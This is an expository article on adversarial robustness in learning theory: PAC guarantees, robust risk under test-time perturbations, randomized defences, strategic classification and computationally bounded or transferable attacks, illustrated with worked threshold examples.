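# Adversarial robustness as a learning guarantee: bounding expected loss on attacked test inputs

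## Learning from a sample, and what an attack on test inputs changes

Adversarial robustness is a trained classifier's ability to give correct answers even when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Spammers, for example, reword their messages until they get past a filter, and an attacker may shift every pixel of a picture by an amount no viewer would notice to fool an image classifier. In learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from examples, robustness is a property of the training method. For nearly every training sample the method might receive, the classifier it produces should have a small expected loss on the altered inputs. This extends an older guarantee for unaltered inputs.

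### The guarantee without an attacker

Leslie Valiant introduced the older guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in 1984. Every input x has a label y, either 0 or 1. For example, the inputs might be medical scans, labeled 1 if they show an abnormality. The pairs (x, y) follow an unknown probability distribution D. The learner receives a training sample S of m pairs drawn independently from D and outputs a hypothesis h, a function from inputs to labels. The loss on a pair is 0 if h(x) = y and 1 otherwise. The risk of h is its expected loss on a fresh pair from D, which for this loss is the probability of a wrong answer.

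The learner cannot compute the risk because it does not know D, but it can compute the training error, the share of the m sample pairs that h gets wrong. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error. If the choice of hypothesis is unrestricted, ERM can fail completely. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a hypothesis that memorises the sample, returning the stored label for any input it has seen and 0 for any other. Its training error is zero, but if the inputs are spread continuously over a region and half of them have the label 1, its risk is one half, no better than random guessing. The learner therefore chooses a hypothesis class H, a set of candidates, before seeing the data, and ERM picks from that set.

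Two things can still go wrong, and each has its own parameter. First, the sample may be unrepresentative. In the textbook's example, a newcomer to an island learns to judge papayas by tasting some. Even if 70% of the papayas are good, the newcomer might by chance taste only bad ones. The confidence parameter δ caps the probability of drawing a sample that misleads the learner. Second, even a representative sample misses fine details of D, so the accuracy parameter ε sets how much excess risk we tolerate. A class H is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size large enough that, for any D, the learner's output has risk at most ε above the lowest risk in H, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S. The smallest such sample size is the sample complexity.

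If some hypothesis in H has zero risk, the problem is realizable, and ε bounds the learner's risk itself. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, so ε bounds only how far the learner's risk exceeds that of the best hypothesis in H, however high that risk is.

### One number worked through

Suppose H holds 1,000 hypotheses, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. How large a sample makes training errors trustworthy?

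Start with a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Its training error is an average of m independent zeros and ones whose mean is its risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages stray, puts the probability of a gap wider than ε at no more than 2·exp(−2mε²). The hypothesis that ERM picks was not fixed beforehand. It depends on the whole sample, so the inequality does not apply to it directly. The way round is to demand that all 1,000 gaps be small at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the chance that any of the 1,000 training errors strays is at most 2,000·exp(−2mε²). Requiring this to be 0.01 or less gives

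m ≥ ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 12.206 / 0.005 ≈ 2,441.2,

so 2,442 examples are enough. The size of the class enters only through a logarithm, and a million hypotheses would raise the figure to just 3,823.

The 2,442 examples put every training error within 0.05 of the corresponding risk, which guarantees only that ERM is within 0.10 of the best hypothesis. The hypothesis ERM picks may have a risk 0.05 above its training error, and the best hypothesis may have a risk 0.05 below its own. Getting ERM within 0.05 means halving the permitted gap, and since the gap enters as a square, this takes four times the data, or 9,765 examples. The realizable case needs far fewer examples. There ERM always finds a hypothesis with no training errors, so it can fail only if a bad hypothesis also makes no training errors. A hypothesis with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability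 at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below exp(−εm). A union bound over 1,000 such hypotheses gives 231 examples for ε = 0.05.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Some infinite classes are easy to learn, even though a union bound over infinitely many hypotheses is useless. One example is the class of thresholds on the real line, which has a hypothesis for every real number a that outputs 1 when the input x is at least a and 0 otherwise. In the realizable setting, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that ln(2/δ)/ε examples suffice, which is 106 for the values above. ERM can return a hypothesis with risk above ε only if, on at least one side of the true threshold, no example lands in the adjacent strip of probability ε, and this quickly becomes unlikely as the sample grows.

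A class should therefore be measured by the patterns of labels it can produce, rather than by its number of hypotheses. This measure is due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a finite set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point, because a threshold below the point labels it 1 and a threshold above it labels it 0. They shatter no pair, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger, so d = 1. Intervals on a line have d = 2, and rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have d = 4. The dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, though a family of sine waves with one parameter has infinite VC dimension.

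If H shatters a set of 2m inputs and the learner sees labels for m of them, those labels carry no information about the rest, because for every way of labeling the rest, some hypothesis in H fits all 2m labels. For any learner there is then a distribution on which some hypothesis in H has zero risk, but the learner's output from m examples has risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If d is infinite, this happens at every sample size, so H is not learnable. If d is finite, H is learnable with agnostic sample complexity (d + log(1/δ))/ε² up to constant factors, which ERM achieves. In the realizable setting ε replaces ε², although the textbook's upper bound has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d.

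### An attacker at test time

All of this assumes that the inputs a classifier receives after training come from the same D as the sample. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that nearly all data-mining algorithms assumed the data was independent of the data miner's activities, while in spam or fraud detection an adversary manipulates the data to evade the classifier. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that this adversary knows the classifier perfectly, and gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers. The problem drew wide attention after Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that neural networks misclassify images after tiny, carefully chosen changes. Such images became known as adversarial examples. The learning-theory treatment dates from 2018, when *PAC-learning in the presence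 of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal) gave the first sample-size bounds for PAC learning under such attacks. The question of how many examples are needed in the worst case to learn a class of given VC dimension under attack stayed open until August and September 2026, when it was settled by *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri).

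These attacks, also called evasion, leave the training sample clean and alter only the inputs given to the trained classifier. Corrupting the training data is a separate problem, called poisoning.

Cullina and colleagues describe the problem as a sequence of steps. The learner receives a clean sample from D and outputs a classifier h. A new pair (x, y) is then drawn from D. The attacker sees both x and y and replaces x with some z, which can depend on h. The classifier receives only z, and it errs if its output differs from y.

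For each input x, the attacker must choose from a perturbation set U(x) of allowed altered versions. Without such a limit, no classifier could succeed. The learner knows the rule that generates these sets. For images, U(x) usually contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ρ. Even with ρ = 8 on a grey scale from 0 to 255, each pixel can take up to 17 values, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels has up to 17^784 altered versions, a number with 965 digits. The theory doesn't require pixels or distances, so U(x) could also be all the emails that a sender can make from x by adding ten words.

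The robust loss of h on (x, y) is 1 if at least one z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 if h answers y on the entire set. The robust risk is its expectation:

R_U(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it fails. This is the probability that a fresh example is one the attacker can turn into an error. Hanneke and Shaeiri call the same quantity the robust error, and Cullina and colleagues call it the adversarial expected risk. The label y stays that of the original input however far z has moved, a convention that some rival definitions drop. If U(x) contains x alone, the robust risk is the ordinary risk, and enlarging the perturbation sets can only raise it.

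The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each example. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let the true label be 1 exactly when x is at least 0.5, and let the attacker move x by up to 0.02 in either direction. The hypothesis with threshold 0.5 has zero ordinary risk. Its error rate would be 1% if random noise moved each input by an amount uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, and 2% if every input moved up by exactly 0.02. An attacker who picks the direction for each input can push any input within 0.02 of the threshold across it, so the robust risk is 4%.

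No other threshold does better than 4% here, so a problem can be realizable without an attacker and agnostic with one. Robust realizability is a stronger condition, which requires some hypothesis in H to be right on the whole of U(x) for almost every example. Here, that would require a gap in the data around 0.5 wide enough that no permitted move carries an input across the threshold.

### The robust guarantee

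With the robust risk in place of the ordinary one, the PAC guarantee keeps its form. Write ĥ for the classifier that the training method produces from the sample S. A method learns H robustly if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there is a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D and every sample of at least that size,

Pr over S of [ R_U(ĥ) ≤ inf over h in H of R_U(h) + ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

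The symbol inf stands for the lowest robust risk of any classifier in H, or the value that these risks approach if no classifier attains it. Whatever source the examples come from, with probability at least 1 − δ the sample leads to a classifier ĥ whose robust risk is at most ε above that value. The classifier ĥ need not belong to H.

The formula involves two sources of chance, one nested inside the other. The outer probability, with its δ, covers the draw of the training sample and any random choices made by the training method. The expectation inside R_U covers the draw of a single test example once ĥ is fixed, and ε is measured in this inner probability. The choice of z is not random, because the maximum assumes that the attacker finds an input that works whenever one exists.

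In the threshold example, the best robust risk was 0.04. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of training samples yield a classifier that an attacker can defeat on at most 9% of fresh examples. The 1% is the maximum chance of drawing a training sample whose classifier misses this bound, not the chance that an attack succeeds. Once training ends, the classifier either meets the bound or doesn't, and an attack on a given example either always succeeds or always fails.

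For a finite class, even the arithmetic is unchanged. Hoeffding's inequality needs a loss between 0 and 1 that, for a fixed hypothesis, depends on one example at a time, and the robust loss qualifies. So 2,442 examples put the robust training errors of all 1,000 hypotheses within 0.05 of their robust risks, whatever the perturbation sets. With 9,765 examples, the learner can pick the hypothesis with the lowest robust training error, and its robust risk will be within 0.05 of the lowest in the class. Infinite classes are harder because the VC dimension depends only on the ways a class can label a set of inputs, whereas the robust loss depends on a hypothesis's predictions across each entire perturbation set. Cullina and colleagues constructed classes of VC dimension 1 whose robust losses have arbitrarily large VC dimension.

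## The attack as a function of the trained classifier

In the robust risk, the attacker moves last, after the learner has trained h on S and a fresh pair (x, y) has been drawn from D. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) presents this order of moves as a game, the way cryptographers define the security of a cipher. The attacker uses h to compute an altered input x′ = A(h, x, y) in U(x), and wins if h(x′) ≠ y.

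A is the attack procedure, a rule that turns a classifier and an example into an altered input. An attacker can choose the rule before h is trained, but what it returns still depends on h. One such rule is "try every input in U(x) and submit the first one that h gets wrong". Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, define an attacker in nearly the same way, except that theirs sees h and x but not y. They also explain that the rule needs some restriction, because an attacker free to return anything could find one misclassified input and submit it every time.

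### Risk under one attack

The risk of h under attack A is the attacker's chance of winning once h is fixed:

R_A(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ 1{h(A(h, x, y)) ≠ y} ].

An attacker who always returns x unchanged gives the ordinary risk, and no attack confined to the perturbation sets gives more than the robust risk R_U(h). On a single example (x, y), if h answers y on all of U(x), both losses are 0 whatever A returns. If some z in U(x) fools h, the robust loss is 1, while the loss under A is 1 only if A returns such a z. So the loss under A never exceeds the robust loss, and averaging over examples preserves the inequality. The two risks are equal exactly when A returns a fooling input on almost every example that has one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that against a known classifier, an attacker who moves each input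 at random is exactly as powerful as one who moves it to a single chosen point.

This inequality is the reason to bound the robust risk. A bound such as the earlier 9% holds against every attack confined to U, including attacks not yet invented and attacks designed with knowledge of S and ĥ. δ need not be split among the possible attacks, because the single event that the robust risk is small covers them all. A low R_A(h), however, shows only that A does badly against h.

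Garg and colleagues also define the attacker's chance of winning the whole game, which includes the draw of S. If the robust risk is at most r + ε with probability at least 1 − δ, this chance is at most r + ε + δ. With r = 0.04, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the attacker has at most a 10% chance of winning.

### When the attack ignores the classifier

Suppose that A depends on x and y but not on h. Then each pair (x, y) from D becomes (A(x, y), y), and these altered pairs follow a distribution D_A that is the same for every hypothesis. The risk of h under A is its ordinary risk on D_A. A learner who knows A can apply it to each training example to get m independent draws from D_A, then run ERM on them. Every ordinary bound holds with the same sample size, for both finite and infinite classes. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) uses this fact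 in an algorithm that holds the attacker's strategy fixed, runs ERM on the altered data to find the best response, then updates the attacker and repeats.

If A uses h, each hypothesis has its own test distribution D_h, the distribution of (A(h, x, y), y). This causes no trouble for a finite class, because the learner can run A against each h on every training example, and Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply as they did to the robust loss. For an infinite class, the ordinary proof replaces the number of hypotheses in the union bound with the number of label patterns that H can produce on the sample inputs. A class with d = 1, for example, produces at most 101 patterns on 100 inputs, out of 2^100 conceivable ones. Under attack, each h labels its own altered versions of those inputs. Two hypotheses that agree on every original input can disagree on the altered ones, so d no longer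 limits the number of patterns of right and wrong answers.

Another classical proof fails because it treats the test input as one more draw from D, so that each of the m + 1 inputs is equally likely to be the one held back for testing. If a learner errs for at most d of the m + 1 choices of held-back input, its expected risk is at most d/(m + 1). *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) points out that this symmetry disappears when an attacker chooses the test input. The classical learner also builds its prediction around the particular input it receives, so it may label two altered versions of the same x differently, and one of those labels must be wrong.

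### Thresholds under a shift of 0.1

A small example shows the difference. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the true label is 1 for inputs of at least 0.5, and the attacker can shift an input by up to 0.1 in either direction. The learner chooses a threshold a and predicts 1 for inputs of at least a.

The fixed attack "always add 0.1" shifts the inputs to the range 0.1 to 1.1, and those with label 1 start at 0.6. The threshold 0.6 therefore has zero loss, and a learner who trains on shifted data will find it or a threshold close to it.

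If the attacker can see the threshold a, an input with label 1 is vulnerable when subtracting 0.1 takes it below a, and an input with label 0 is vulnerable when adding 0.1 takes it to a or above. For a between 0.4 and 0.6, the vulnerable inputs with label 1 run from 0.5 up to a + 0.1, a share of a − 0.4, and those with label 0 run from a − 0.1 up to 0.5, a share of 0.6 − a. The two shares add up to 0.2. When a is below 0.4 or above 0.6, one of the shares alone exceeds 0.2. Every threshold therefore has a robust risk of at least 0.2, including the one with zero loss against the fixed attack.

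| Attack | Risk at a = 0.4 | Risk at a = 0.5 | Risk at a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always add 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Always subtract 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Add 0.1 to label 0, subtract 0.1 from label 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worst shift for each input (robust risk) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Retraining against the latest attack doesn't help. When the attacker adds 0.1, the learner moves its threshold to 0.6. The attacker sees this and subtracts 0.1 instead, so the learner moves the threshold to 0.4, and the attacker goes back to adding. After each retraining, the learner has zero risk on its training data but a risk of 0.2 on the attacked test data.

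A fixed attack can still be strong. The fourth attack in the table uses the label but does not depend on the threshold. After it, both labels are equally common at every point between 0.4 and 0.6, so no classifier has a risk below 0.2 on the altered data. Even so, if the class of classifiers is rich, training on this attack's output cannot replace minimising the robust risk. A classifier that alternates between 0 and 1 in very narrow bands from 0.4 to 0.6 also has a risk of 0.2 on the altered data, but an attacker who sees those bands can cause errors on nearly every input between 0.3 and 0.7, which gives a robust risk of about 0.4.

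### Attacking before or after the coin toss

A classifier can try to hide which hypothesis it will use by drawing one at random from a known mixture each time it receives an input. The effect of this depends on whether the attacker chooses x′ before or after the draw.

In an example from Meunier and colleagues, half of the inputs sit at x = 0 with label 0, and a quarter sit at each of −1 and 1 with label 1. The attacker can move an input by at most 1. The classifier f₁ answers 1 only below −1/2, and f₂ answers 1 only above 1/2. Moving an input from 0 to −1 fools only f₁, and moving it to 1 fools only f₂. If a fair coin picks the classifier after the attacker has moved, either attack succeeds with probability 1/2. If the attacker sees the result of the toss first, the attack succeeds with probability 1. Inputs at −1 and 1 are misclassified in both cases, because moving them to 0 fools both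 classifiers. The total risk is therefore 3/4 if the attacker moves before the toss and 1 if the attacker moves after it. The robust risk of f₁ or f₂ alone is also 1.

In formulas, write θ for the hypothesis drawn. An attacker who moves before the toss achieves

E over (x, y) of [ max over z in U(x) of Pr over θ { θ(z) ≠ y } ],

while for an attacker who moves after it the maximum goes inside the average over θ. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, calculate the difference exactly. For each example, take the share of the mixture that the attacker could fool one classifier at a time, and subtract the largest share that any single altered input fools. They call the result the matching penny gap, after the coin-guessing game. The risk of the mixture is the average robust risk of its members minus the expected gap.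 In the three-point example the gap is 1/2 at x = 0 and zero elsewhere, so the risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

The gap can be as large as 1. This happens with a single example at the origin and all the linear classifiers whose boundaries just touch the disc of reachable inputs, each at a different point. Each classifier has a robust risk of 1, but a mixture spread evenly over them has a risk of 0, because any one altered input fools at most one classifier, which the random draw picks with probability zero. For thresholds the gap is always zero, because if subtracting 0.1 from an input fools any threshold in the mixture, it fools every other vulnerable one too.

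Randomization helps only if the classifier makes a fresh, secret random choice for every input. If a learner uses randomness only during training, the attacker already knows the outcome when choosing the attack. A majority vote of several classifiers, which Montasser's proof relies on, also uses no randomness at test time.

### A game between classifier and attacker

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of classifier and attack as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The defender picks a classifier h, and the attacker picks a rule that moves each input by at most a fixed distance and can depend on the input's label. In a pure Nash equilibrium, both players choose without randomizing, and neither can do better by changing only their own choice.

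In the threshold example, a = 0.5 and the attack that shifts each input according to its label form such an equilibrium, because the attacker cannot get more than 0.2 against that threshold and no classifier can get below 0.2 against that attack. Equilibria of this kind, which Pinot and colleagues call trivial, depend on an attacker who moves every input, even where the move changes nothing. Pinot and colleagues find this unrealistic, so they penalize the attacker by a weight λ, between 0 and 1, times either the share of inputs moved or the average distance.

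They prove that no pure equilibrium exists with either penalty. The threshold example shows why. Against a = 0.5, an attacker penalized for every move will shift only the inputs that can cross the threshold. Inputs with label 1 between 0.5 and 0.6 move down into the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, and inputs with label 0 in that lower interval move up. Each interval now holds only inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so the defender can swap the answers on both intervals and make no errors. The attacker then has reason to change the attack again. Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed to work on unknown classifiers is always weaker than one tailored to a given classifier, and that no deterministic defence is optimal against every attack.

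Their second theorem is that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture does better. Let h₁ be a deterministic classifier and h₂ the classifier that does best against the attacker's best reply to h₁. Using h₁ with a probability α that is below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ, and h₂ otherwise, strictly lowers the attacker's payoff, even after the attacker adapts to the mixture. In the example, let λ = 0.2 and let the penalty be λ times the share of inputs moved. Against the threshold 0.5 alone, the attack succeeds on 0.2 of the inputs and the penalty is 0.2 × 0.2, so the payoff is 0.16. If the defender uses the swapped classifier one time in ten, each attack on those inputs succeeds with probability 0.9, and the payoff falls to 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14.

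Without the penalty, the gain disappears. The attacker still succeeds 90% of the time on inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. Attacks on inputs just outside that range, between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.7, now incur no penalty and succeed 10% of the time. The total is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2, as before.

This agrees with a general result for two labels and no penalty. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that any randomised classifier can be replaced by a deterministic one with a robust risk at least as low, which outputs 1 whenever the randomised classifier's probability of outputting 1 exceeds some cut-off. The randomised classifier's risk is at least the average of the deterministic risks over all cut-offs, so some cut-off does at least as well. In the three-point example, a cut-off below 1/2 gives a classifier that outputs 1 on both outer stretches and has a robust risk of 1. A higher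 cut-off gives a classifier that always outputs 0 and has a robust risk of 1/2. The average of these risks is 3/4, the same as the mixture's. The second classifier is neither f₁ nor f₂, so randomising can still help a defender who must choose from a limited class. The result fails with more than two labels. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct distributions on which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

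If both sides may randomise and the attacker incurs no penalty, it doesn't matter who moves first. Meunier and colleagues prove that the lowest robust risk the defender can approach with a mixture of classifiers equals the highest risk the attacker can force by committing to a randomised attack without seeing the classifier. The proof doesn't provide a good mixture for real data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy under attack for a mixture of two networks, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist attacks. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, citing later work, describe the existing methods for training such mixtures as inadequate.

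### People who respond to a classifier without wanting it to fail

Some responses depend on h without aiming to cause errors. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books. In the model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier f, and a player called Contestant can then change the input at a cost known to both. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes the input only if f rejects it and reaching an accepted input costs less than 2. Jury wants f's answer to match the true label of the original input. Unlike an attacker, Contestant wants to be accepted whether or not that answer is correct.

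Suppose that in the threshold example everyone wants the label 1 and can move by up to 0.1. With threshold a, people receive that label if their original x is at least a − 0.1. The threshold 0.6 then gives the label 1 to exactly those who started at 0.5 or above. It makes no errors, although its robust risk is 0.2 and its ordinary risk is 0.1, because the moves correct the mistakes it would make on the original inputs. Robust risk is still a valid upper limit, since the moves stay within the perturbation sets, but it is a poor guide to the best threshold because it is 0.2 for every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, while the actual risk falls from 0.2 to 0 over that range. Enlarging the perturbation sets can never lower the robust risk, but it can lower the actual risk when people respond in this way.

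The guarantee keeps the same form. Hardt and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, Jury's accuracy be within ε of the best that any published classifier could achieve once Contestant responds. They meet this requirement efficiently for separable costs, where moving from x to x′ costs c₂(x′) − c₁(x), or nothing if that is negative. Whatever f Jury publishes, a person is then accepted exactly when c₁(x) exceeds a cut-off set by the lowest c₂ among accepted inputs. Jury therefore only has to learn a threshold on a single number, which is easy. For general costs, even approximating the optimum is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) places the problem within the broader study of predictions that change the data they are later tested on.

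Much of the sample-size analysis also holds if the learner knows how people respond. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound work as before, because the learner can simulate the response to each hypothesis on each training example. Unlike the worst-case attack, the response doesn't depend on y, so it turns h into another classifier of the original input, h′, which outputs 1 on x if h outputs 1 on some input within reach of x. Learning under strategic responses is then ordinary learning with the class of all such h′, and the number of examples needed depends on that class's VC dimension.

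Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that if each input has at most k possible moves, the dimension grows only to about d·log k, up to a factor logarithmic in d, and ERM on the simulated losses is close to optimal. They also prove that the factor log k is unavoidable in general.

With infinitely many possible moves, the induced class can have a much larger VC dimension than the original class. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct examples on the real line. For every set T of whole numbers from 1 to n, one hypothesis accepts only the points i + t for i in T, where t is a small decimal that encodes T. No two hypotheses accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If people can move by up to 1/3, someone at i + 1/3 can reach an accepted point exactly when i is in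 T. The induced class therefore shatters n points, and a refinement of the construction makes its dimension infinite for every positive radius. They also show that the induced class is learnable if both the hypotheses and the allowed moves can be described by formulas built from arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms, with a fixed number of adjustable parameters. This condition covers linear classifiers, neural networks with common activation functions, and the usual distances.

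## Attackers with limited knowledge, queries or computing power

The robust risk assumes an attacker who finds a fooling input whenever one exists. Many real attackers are weaker. They may lack the time to search, never see the classifier, or submit altered inputs more or less at random. For a set of such attackers, the quantity to bound is the highest risk under attack, R_A(h), that any of them can achieve. Every bound on the robust risk already covers these attackers if they stay inside the perturbation sets. A separate bound for weak attackers is useful when the robust risk is too high or when lowering it would take too many examples, but it doesn't cover stronger attackers.

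### Too little time to search

Cryptography relies on attackers having limited computing power. By trying every key, an attacker with unlimited time can break any cipher that encrypts long messages with a short key, but the search would take too long in practice. Garg and colleagues asked whether the same limit could protect classifiers.

In their security game, the attacker receives a fresh pair (x, y) and returns x′. Before returning x′, the attacker can query the trained classifier h on any input and draw more examples from D. Inputs are bit strings, and x′ may differ from x in at most b bits. The classifier may output ⋆ instead of a label to flag suspected tampering. An attacker who has changed x wins only if h(x′) is neither y nor ⋆. An attacker who returns x unchanged wins whenever h(x) ≠ y, so a false alarm on a clean input counts as an error. Without this rule, the risk under attack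 could be lower than the ordinary risk.

A classifier has computational risk at most r if every attacker that runs in time polynomial in the input length n wins with probability at most r plus a negligible amount. An amount is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. The PAC guarantee has the same form as before, but computational risk replaces ordinary risk.

Garg and colleagues use digital signatures to show that computational risk can be far below robust risk. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but no efficient attacker can forge one for a new message. Suppose that a classifier h errs on 2% of clean inputs and that an unlimited attacker can fool it on 90% of them by changing b bits. In a new problem built from this one, every input x comes with a signature and the public key that verifies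 it, with a fresh key pair for each input. The new classifier checks the signature and outputs h(x) if it is valid and ⋆ if it is not.

An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the classifier still outputs h(x) or outputs ⋆. Changing x requires a valid signature for the new x, which an efficient attacker cannot produce. The attacker could also try to swap in a public key whose secret key they know, but an error-correcting code spreads the public key over many bits, and replacing it would require changing a fixed fraction of them, which exceeds the budget. The computational risk therefore stays at 2% plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge a signature by exhaustive search. Because signatures are short, this attacker can raise the risk to 90% by changing only a few more than b bits. The classifier contains no secret, so its safety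 doesn't depend on hiding its code.

Some classifiers must always output a label, such as one that reads traffic signs for a car. For these, Garg and colleagues give a second construction. Inputs with label 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, and inputs with label 0 carry many copies of an invalid one. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil every copy to change a 1 to a 0, which exceeds the budget, or forge a signature to change a 0 to a 1. The ordinary risk is zero and the computational risk is negligible. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one signature in every input with label 0. These make up half the inputs, so the robust risk is at least 1/2.

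These problems are artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for natural ones such as image classification. They also cite a 2019 result by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showing that, in some settings, limiting the attacker to polynomial time does not help the defender. When the parts of an input are independent and distance is the number of changed parts, such an attacker can still find fooling inputs with relatively few changes.

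Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that the computational risk is at most α, the robust risk is at least β, and β exceeds α by more than a vanishingly small amount. Suppose also that training, sampling from D and checking distances are all efficient. Then some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, are hard on average. After training h and drawing (x, y), one can write a logical formula whose solutions are exactly the inputs x′ within the budget that h gets wrong. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but an efficient attacker finds one with probability only about α. Combining many such formulas gives a way to generate formulas that almost always have solutions, but that no efficient algorithm can solve with more than negligible probability. If P equalled NP, efficient attackers would therefore succeed about as often as unlimited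 ones. So a bound on computational risk that is well below the robust risk always rests on an unproved hardness assumption, unlike a bound on the robust risk.

### Attackers who never see the classifier

Inputs that fool one model often fool others, so an attacker may not need to see the target model. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies when a single attack works against every defender with limited resources. The October 2026 version measures resources by circuit size, the number of logic gates a party uses. There is no perturbation set, so attackers may submit any input. Since a submitted input may have no original to compare it with, an answer counts as wrong if it is wrong for the submitted input. Defenders may flag inputs as suspicious.

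The definitions differ in who moves first. In a transferable attack, the attacker sends an input without seeing any model. Every defender up to a given size must get such inputs wrong fairly often and flag them about as often as natural inputs. In an adversarial defence, the defender first publishes a flagging rule and a model with low error on natural inputs, keeping only some random bits private. For every attacker up to a given size, either the model must answer the attacker's inputs mostly correctly, or the rule must flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

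A transferable attack must both cause errors and avoid notice, because an attacker could meet the first requirement alone by sending inputs unlike anything in the data, and the second alone by forwarding a natural input. An adversarial defence is a single defender who withstands every attack. The lack of a transferable attack means only that each attack has some defender who withstands it, possibly a different one each time, so it doesn't by itself supply a defence.

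For classification, Gluch and colleagues prove that one of the two always exists, provided that the party who commits first has roughly the square of the opponents' resources. If that party has a trillion gates, for example, its opponents have at most about a million, less a logarithmic factor. The task must also be learnable by circuits of about the smaller size. Suppose that such circuits can reach 1% error with 99% confidence. Then at least one of the following exists:

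- an attack on which every small defender errs at least 10% of the time, with flag rates within one percentage point of those on natural inputs;
- a defence against which every small attacker either causes errors less than 25% of the time or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points.

The second guarantee is weak. If the rule flags about half of all inputs, detecting a shift that small takes on the order of a hundred million inputs. The guarantee still improves on an earlier theorem by Gluch and others, which allowed the flag rates to differ by 80 percentage points for an attack of the same strength. The new theorem also guarantees the attack or the defence only for at least half of all input lengths, in a limiting sense.

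The proof sets up a zero-sum game between all small attackers and all small defenders. The defender's payoff is the probability of a correct answer plus the difference in flag rates. Each side has a nearly optimal mixture, a strategy that picks at random from about √S circuits of size about √S. One circuit of size about S can carry out the whole mixture, which is where the square comes from. If the game favours the attacker, the attacker's mixture is a transferable attack. If it favours the defender, the defender publishes an ordinary trained model f and keeps the mixture for flagging. The defender privately tosses a coin to decide whether to flag the inputs that the mixture flags or those on which the mixture's label disagrees with f. Two correct labels must agree in a classification task, so a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong.

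Public-key encryption gives an explicit transferable attack. Each natural input consists of a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and the true label is the encrypted bit. The task is trivial to learn because the input also contains the label unencrypted. The attacker replaces this unencrypted bit with a random one. No efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, or tell the altered inputs from natural ones, unless it can break the encryption. A defender could generate altered inputs with their correct labels and train on them, and the ordinary sample-size bounds for a fixed attack would still apply, but finding a good hypothesis would amount to breaking the encryption.

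Thresholds, by contrast, have a defence that works against attackers of any size. The learner picks a threshold that fits the sample and flags any input that two such thresholds would classify differently. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it flags at most 11% of natural inputs on average. The true threshold also fits the sample, so the learner flags every input that fools the chosen threshold. An attack that succeeds 30% of the time therefore raises the flag rate to at least 30%, an increase of at least 19 percentage points.

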